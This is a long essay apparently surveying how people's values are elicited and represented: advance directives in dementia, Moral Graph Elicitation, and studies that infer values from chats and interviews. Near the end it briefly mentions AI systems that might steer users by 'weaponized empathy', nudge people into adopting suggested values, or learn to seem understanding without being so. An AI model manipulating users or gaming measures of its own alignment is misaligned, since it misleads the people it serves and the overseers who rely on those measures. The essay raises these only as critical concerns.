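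Some critics would rather help people speak for themselves beforehand. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care and complete advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for advance directives have achieved little, but they welcome a suggestion that could satisfy both sides, in which a predictor drafts a directive while the person is well and she corrects it. A wrong guess about S would then have been harmless, and might even have prompted her to say what she thought.

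### Margo

Even a clear directive may not settle what to do. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, wrote about a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. He visited her every day, and she was always pleased to see him, though she never used his name. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. In an art class she painted nearly the same picture every time. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known".

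The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and added an imaginary directive. In his version, Margo had signed a document years earlier, while mentally competent, saying that if she ever developed Alzheimer's disease, she was to receive no treatment for any other life-threatening illness. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and Dworkin asks whether her doctors should give them to her.

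Dworkin thinks they have a strong reason to follow the directive, and his argument distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things, such as a good meal or a walk in the woods. They matter because of how the experience feels, so someone who doesn't care for walks misses nothing by staying in. Critical interests are interests in what makes a life good as a whole, such as being close to one's children or doing worthwhile work. A person can be wrong about these, and she may look back and think she spent her life on the wrong things. Critical interests are close to what Taylor calls strong evaluation.

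Antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests, because she enjoys her days. But Dworkin holds that she still has the critical interests she formed earlier, even though she has forgotten them. If she thought that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, prolonging her life harms her, however cheerful she is. People accept something similar when they keep a promise to a friend who has died.

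He also asks why we should respect people's choices about their own lives. One answer is that people usually know best what is good for them. This would count against the directive, since Margo had never had dementia when she signed it. Dworkin prefers the answer that people are entitled to shape their lives by their own convictions, even when they choose badly. Margo could exercise this right when she signed the directive, but she has since lost the capacity to do so. He contrasts her with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions but begs for one while still competent, and so can still change his mind. Dworkin allows that doctors might find it unforgivable to let Margo die, but says that keeping her alive for that reason would override her autonomy.

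### Dresser and Jaworska

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this gives a signed form too much weight. People often write directives with little idea of what dementia is like, and without the discussion a doctor would insist on before an operation. Many also don't think of their lives as a story that needs the right ending. Dresser thinks doctors should attend mainly to the patient in front of them, who can still be comfortable or afraid. She also questions whether Margo is the same person as the woman who signed, since severe dementia destroys so much of what connects them.

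The doubt about identity is the weakest of these points, because it would also imply that Margo had no claim on the other woman's savings. The point about forms is much stronger. In a 1992 study, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue treatment if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how strictly others should follow their answer. Thirty-nine per cent would allow no departure from their answer, while 31 per cent would let their doctor and surrogate override it completely if that seemed best for the patient. A directive that doesn't say how strictly to follow it leaves out something patients disagree about.

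The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's view of values but denies that dementia removes them as early as he supposes. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that people can value something without being able to survey their whole lives. They need only be such that they would think it a mistake to stop caring about it, and judge themselves by how well they live up to it. Alzheimer's disease usually impairs memory first, so the ability to value things may outlast a person's grasp of their own past. Jaworska's examples include Dr B, a patient whom the psychologist Steven Sabat knew. Dr B cared a great deal about taking part in Sabat's research, which he thought important, and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler.

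If Jaworska is right, carers should first find out whether a patient still values anything, and then help the patient act on it. A patient like Dr B can have a present conviction, not just a liking, that competes with an old directive. It is hard to say whether Margo could have one. Firlik shows that she was happy, but someone might have had to spend months with her, as Sabat did with Dr B, to learn whether she still thought anything mattered.

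Margo's case is awkward for the view that values must be articulated by the person who holds them. She articulated hers in writing, with this situation in mind, but people disagree about whether she still holds them. Neither the document nor a statistical predictor can settle that. A predictor trained on her letters from before the illness would presumably predict the choice in her directive, while one trained on her recent behaviour would predict that she wants the antibiotics, and somebody would have to choose between them.

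Dr B's case raises a different problem for the view that only a person's own clear statement of their values counts. He struggled for words, and other people had to help him say what he cared about and find ways for him to act on it. The view implies that he lost his values when he could no longer state them clearly, but he plainly still had some.

A more modest version of the view is still defensible. It holds that a person's own words about her care outrank other people's guesses about what she would have said. That would have been enough for S. A single sentence from her about feeding tubes would have been a better guide than her husband, her parents or a predictor, and as far as anyone could tell, she no longer felt anything that could count against it. Margo's doctors would also have her earlier statement, but her present enjoyment of life could count against it.

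## Interviews by a language model: helping people state their values

Few people get as much help as Dr B did in putting what they care about into words. A language model can interview thousands of people at once. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method that relies on this, called Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about what matters to them and writes up each person's answer. Participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser. The method is meant to give AI developers something better to train on than comparisons between pairs of AI responses.

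### What people pay attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues turn Taylor's idea of strong evaluation into a definition a chatbot can work with. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If a woman is looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend, she wants it to be open and to be intimate enough for a proper conversation. Both criteria affect her choice, but only the second reflects something she cherishes.

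To find such criteria, the chatbot asks people what they pay attention to when they choose. A value here is a set of things that a person often attends to together, and the person sees attending to them as part of living well. The chatbot writes each value on a card, with a title, a short summary and a list of what to attend to. The cards make vague words more precise. Three people who say they value honesty might get three different cards, because one attends to the limits of her evidence, another to ways his words could mislead, and the third to whether what she says feels true to her.

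The definition fits some values better than others. An honest shopkeeper may never notice opportunities to cheat. His honesty shows in what he doesn't consider, so a list of what he attends to could easily omit it. The definition is also looser than Taylor's. He thinks the standards in a strong evaluation hold whether or not anyone wants them to, whereas a card records only what a particular person treats as important.

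### From a slogan to a card

Participants in the trial picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Participants told a chatbot built on GPT-4 what a good reply should take into account.

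Most people don't describe their values as things they attend to, and many begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot could then ask what they pay attention to in similar choices, or what good thing a rule is meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when they lived by the value or, if they couldn't think of one, about someone they admire.

One participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked for a personal story, and she quoted a commandment. When it asked again, she said she had once thought she was pregnant. She was at college and already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

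The chatbot offered a Christian woman a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She agreed, provided the user was a Christian, because she believed that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion would violate her own faith. The chatbot explained that the card was only about her values, but she still refused. It then asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and proposed no change to the card.

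Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success, and it did draw out her memory of college, which explains far more about her than her opening statement did. A questionnaire would almost certainly have missed it. But little of this reached the card, which leaves out her fear, other people's feelings, and the condition she kept repeating. The card also lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", though she used neither word.

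The wording of a participant's card may even have come from somebody else. After each interview, the program searches for an existing card that seems to express the participant's value. If it finds one, it shows her that card instead of a new one written from her interview.

### Which card is wiser?

A developer can't tell from a collection of cards what to do when two of them conflict. Counting votes would favour whichever value is most common, so Klingefjord and colleagues ask which value is wiser in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another if she no longer needs the second in that context once she has learned to choose by the first.

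They describe two ways this can happen. The new value may clarify what was really important about the old one, an idea they take from Taylor. Or it may balance the old value against something else that matters, an idea they take from Ruth Chang, whose view of commitment was discussed earlier in connection with Sartre's student. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone torn between honesty and tact. She might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which would explain when each should come first.

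Participants found it hard to compare two cards directly, so GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who move from one value to another. In one, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success and forced himself to stick to routines until he felt exhausted. Then he talked to a friend about astronomy and found himself reading about it for hours. He concluded that curiosity leads to achievement in a more enjoyable and lasting way. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one in a network called the moral graph.

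To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. A card's score depends on how many cards link to it and on how high those cards score themselves:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u)

The sum covers every card u that links to v. N is the number of cards, L(u) is the number of links leaving u, and d is usually 0.85.

Suppose participants judge card A wiser than three other cards, and card B wiser than only card A. If there are no other links, each of the three lowest cards has the same score, b. Card A then scores b + 0.85 × 3b = 3.55b, and card B scores b + 0.85 × 3.55b, or about 4.02b. B ranks first even though it has one link and A has three. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following up the referrals.

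They hope this will let experience count without anyone appointing experts. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one card, which came from about 13 people (22 per cent of those interviews). The method can also magnify a mistake, because B ranks first in the example entirely because of one story.

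### Five hundred Americans

The trial involved 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent reached a card. After the program merged duplicates, there were 85 values and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants.

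Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two 300-person comparison studies on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements. An earlier project had used the site to write principles for a chatbot, some of which were almost useless, such as "The AI should be fun". Participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher than Pol.is on every question the researchers compared.

They also stress how coherent the graph was. It contained only one small loop, where the links from a value lead back to it, and this is impressive for a subject like abortion. But with barely more links than cards, there was little opportunity for loops. The model also set the direction of each story. If it consistently placed curiosity above discipline, the links would tend to agree with each other even if participants merely accepted them. Each link also had few votes. Five hundred people reading three stories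 each would give 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per link on average.

Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants a mixture of cards, some from interviews about the question they had picked and some from interviews about the other two. Participants endorsed 38.2 per cent of the first kind and 38.3 per cent of the second. The researchers conclude that the cards apply well to new situations. A less favourable explanation is that many cards are too general to give much guidance in any situation. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because the program had picked cards that resembled each participant's own.

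Participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs was in a fair position. Elsewhere the researchers describe this as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a participant could think the position fair and still prefer her own value, just as a voter can think an election fair and still prefer the candidate who lost.

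### Found, improved or suggested?

The language model asks the questions, drafts the card and writes the stories, so it isn't obvious whose values end up in the graph. Perhaps the interview finds values that people already had but couldn't put into words. It might also improve those values, as Taylor would expect of a good articulation. Participants reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them than at the start. Or the model may suggest attractive values that people then accept as their own.

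People's approval doesn't settle this, because they would probably approve in all three cases. In the choice blindness experiments, many people defended political opinions they had never expressed, and a pleasantly worded card is easier to accept than the opposite of one's own opinion. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95 per cent of participants felt well represented by the card they had after the program merged duplicates. This could mean that the program merged cards accurately, or that almost anyone would be happy with almost any card. To find out, researchers could show some participants a card from a randomly chosen stranger. The Christian participant is some evidence against the second explanation, since she repeatedly objected to her card.

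The stories raise the same problem more sharply. The astronomy story would be easy to reverse. A woman follows her curiosity from one hobby to the next and never finishes anything, until a strict piano teacher shows her that she needed discipline. If one group read the original and another the reversal, and most people in each said the narrator had become wiser, we would learn more about the writing than about curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may bias the stories and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing one can sway people. They suggest using real changes of mind from users' conversations instead. This would be closer to Taylor, who was interested in whether a person understands more after such a change than before.

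Interviewing people again a month later, with a different chatbot or a human interviewer, would show whether they gave much the same account of their values. It would be harder to show that anyone's values had improved. An outsider could point to the harm that dirty water did to the women near Mahabubnagar, but no comparable fact shows that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and which is wiser may well depend on the child.

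So the interviews probably find something, at least when the questions lead people to describe their own lives. The evidence for the ranking is much weaker.

### A grammar for values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later joined a larger group to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), which argues that making AI systems respect people's values won't achieve much unless the companies and markets around them do too. A user may want meaningful connection, but the platform measures daily users, and investors see only quarterly revenue. The paper calls for each level of this "stack" of institutions to preserve information about what people value.

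The proposed "thick models of value" restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values are right, much as grammar restricts how sentences are formed without determining their content. Moral Graph Elicitation is their most developed example. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant built on this approach might find out whether she cares about vitality and the joy of moving, instead of assuming that she wants better test results.

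Edelman and colleagues also warn that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what a user would have said herself from an option that the model suggested and she simply accepted. They raise this as an objection to recording values as ordinary text, and they think a more structured format offers some protection. Structure can help keep out slogans, but the warning still applies to their own example. "Feelings of loyalty and blessing" fits the format of a values card, and the format doesn't show whether the user or the model thought of it.

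Their open questions include how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation, and whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system as users would want. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph and expected to learn soon whether people preferred it. The later paper still describes thick models as mostly theoretical.

Its boldest suggestion is that AI representatives could use moral graphs to negotiate for citizens, for example over a building project, when decisions come too fast for polling. The representatives would then be specifying people's values from outside, though based on what those people had once said about themselves. A family about to lose their house to the project could fairly complain that nobody had asked them about it.

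### Values from small talk

A dedicated interview may not be necessary, since many people already tell chatbots about their day. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how much a model could learn from such conversations. They recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 through personal and professional contacts. The group was culturally varied but included several students and recent graduates. Participants chatted with a bot called Day, which was instructed to act like a curious friend. The instructions didn't mention values. On average, each participant sent Day 159 messages over 24 days.

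The participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that gives scores for 19 values. A model then answered the same questionnaire for each of them, using only their chats. Its answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and was within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6 per cent of the time. That is better than chance but not very close. Two people answering at random would be within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time.

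Participants then saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of them (75 per cent) thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. With so few people, the true share who would prefer their own could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. People also naturally favour a chart based on their own answers, which makes the five who chose the model's more interesting. Some of them could explain their choice. One had misread several questions, and another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle and that she might have been more opinionated if she had taken the questionnaire again.

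The model often went wrong because it had to treat whatever came up as evidence. It scored one man low on caring about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, which he thought was "super forced" reasoning. It scored another man high on wanting power over people because he enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react. From a woman's description of herself as painfully shy, it inferred that avoiding shame was extremely important to her, but she said she didn't really care what others thought.

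The model also assumed that participants didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One participant had rated the security and stability of his country at 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never talked about it, but people who live in a stable country seldom discuss its stability with a friend. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it, saying that he really didn't think about the subject. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value because the explanation sounded plausible. Yun and colleagues worry about the second possibility, and note that several participants changed their view of themselves after reading such explanations.

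People were suggestible only up to a point, though. In another part of the study, models answered questions on each participant's behalf, including three the participant had written. Participants rated how much the answers to those three sounded like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers based on their questionnaire averaged 4.62. Answers from a model with randomly chosen values averaged 3.70, and those from a model designed to be their opposite averaged 2.27. A stranger's values card would therefore probably not satisfy everyone, though 3.70 is fairly high for random values.

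Yun and colleagues also found that the model tended to overrate people's attachment to independence and underrate their attachment to tradition. This matters for the moral graph, where curiosity ranked as wiser than discipline and the top religious value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the individual's own conscience. Americans may sincerely think these values wiser, but if GPT-4 had a similar bias when it wrote the stories, that bias would have pushed the results in the same direction.

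By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Several had been surprised by connections between parts of their lives that they hadn't noticed, and some felt exposed. One said the chatbot had seen only one side of her, as if she were the moon. Seventeen worried that companies would use the technology to build profiles of people's values. Yun and colleagues call the danger "weaponized empathy", where a system uses its apparent understanding of people to steer them.

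### Two hours of talk

Longer interviews give a model much more information about a person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 1,000 Americans, each of whom had spoken to an AI interviewer for two hours. A language model used each transcript to answer surveys and take part in experiments as that person would. The participants did the same surveys and experiments themselves, and repeated some of them two weeks later to show how consistent they were. They came from an online panel that people had chosen to join, with quotas for different groups, so they weren't a random sample of the country.

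The 85 per cent figure that encouraged the designers of the patient preference predictor came from these simulations. According to *InterviewSim* (2026), they reproduced people's attitudes more closely than simulations given only demographic facts. The hospice worker's case would lead us to expect this, because few of the many women of 45 with her income and education share her reasons.

A simulation can predict people's survey answers well without identifying their values. If a woman tells the interviewer that she goes to church every week, the model can answer a survey question about churchgoing by repeating what she said. Park and colleagues now check the survey questions for overlap with the interview, and they have repeated their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the GPT-4o they used before. But even if a simulation predicted every answer, somebody would still have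 to read the woman's own explanation in the interview transcript to learn why she goes to church.

Two-hour interviews are also expensive to collect. *InterviewSim* avoids this by using existing public interviews. The drawback is that people in these interviews are often talking to an audience.

Some researchers doubt that interviews are the right starting point, because people often can't state their values directly. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, had people play themselves in a role-playing game. A researcher described realistic situations, and the players made decisions and justified them to one another. A language model then turned notes on the game into a written moral profile of each player, and the researchers tested whether it could use the profile to predict the player's answers to new dilemmas. They consider the results promising but describe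 the study as a proof of concept. The method combines watching people with asking them questions, and it could suit people like those Ebels-Duggan describes, who are committed to something but can say little about why. Because the players don't write their own profiles, they would still need a chance to object to them.

### Feeling understood

Most of these studies ask people whether a system has understood them, each in its own way. In October, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published a standard questionnaire for this in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They begin with an imaginary assistant that answers a lecturer's email. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses because the lecturer has refused such requests before. But the lecturer would have granted this one, because in a case this serious she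 cares more about the student than about being consistent.

The questionnaire began with 1,429 items from earlier studies, which seven experts and about 600 members of the public helped reduce to 13. Responses from a separate sample of 259 people confirmed that the items measure two different things. Eight items concern the system's understanding, such as whether it "can put itself in my shoes", and five concern what it does, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted".

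Users seem to judge an assistant's actions separately from how well it understands people, so an assistant can act badly and lose relatively little of its reputation for understanding. In one test, some people read about a travel assistant that planned a cheap trip to London, while others read about one that sent the traveller to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The second assistant scored nearly one standard deviation lower for its actions but only about half a standard deviation lower for understanding. In another test, people watched a self-driving car make either a careful or a risky left turn, and their ratings of its understanding differed even less.

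These participants, all from the United States and Britain, judged scenes they had only watched or read about. Someone who has seen a short film of a car turning left can hardly tell whether the car "knows why I prefer a certain action", which is one of the questionnaire's items. Hegemann and colleagues accept that the questionnaire should also be tried with people using real systems.

They also suggest that developers could use the scores to train AI systems, but warn that such a system might learn to seem understanding without being so. They recommend combining the scores with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. The lecturer, for example, could answer twenty difficult requests herself before she went away, and then compare her replies with the assistant's.
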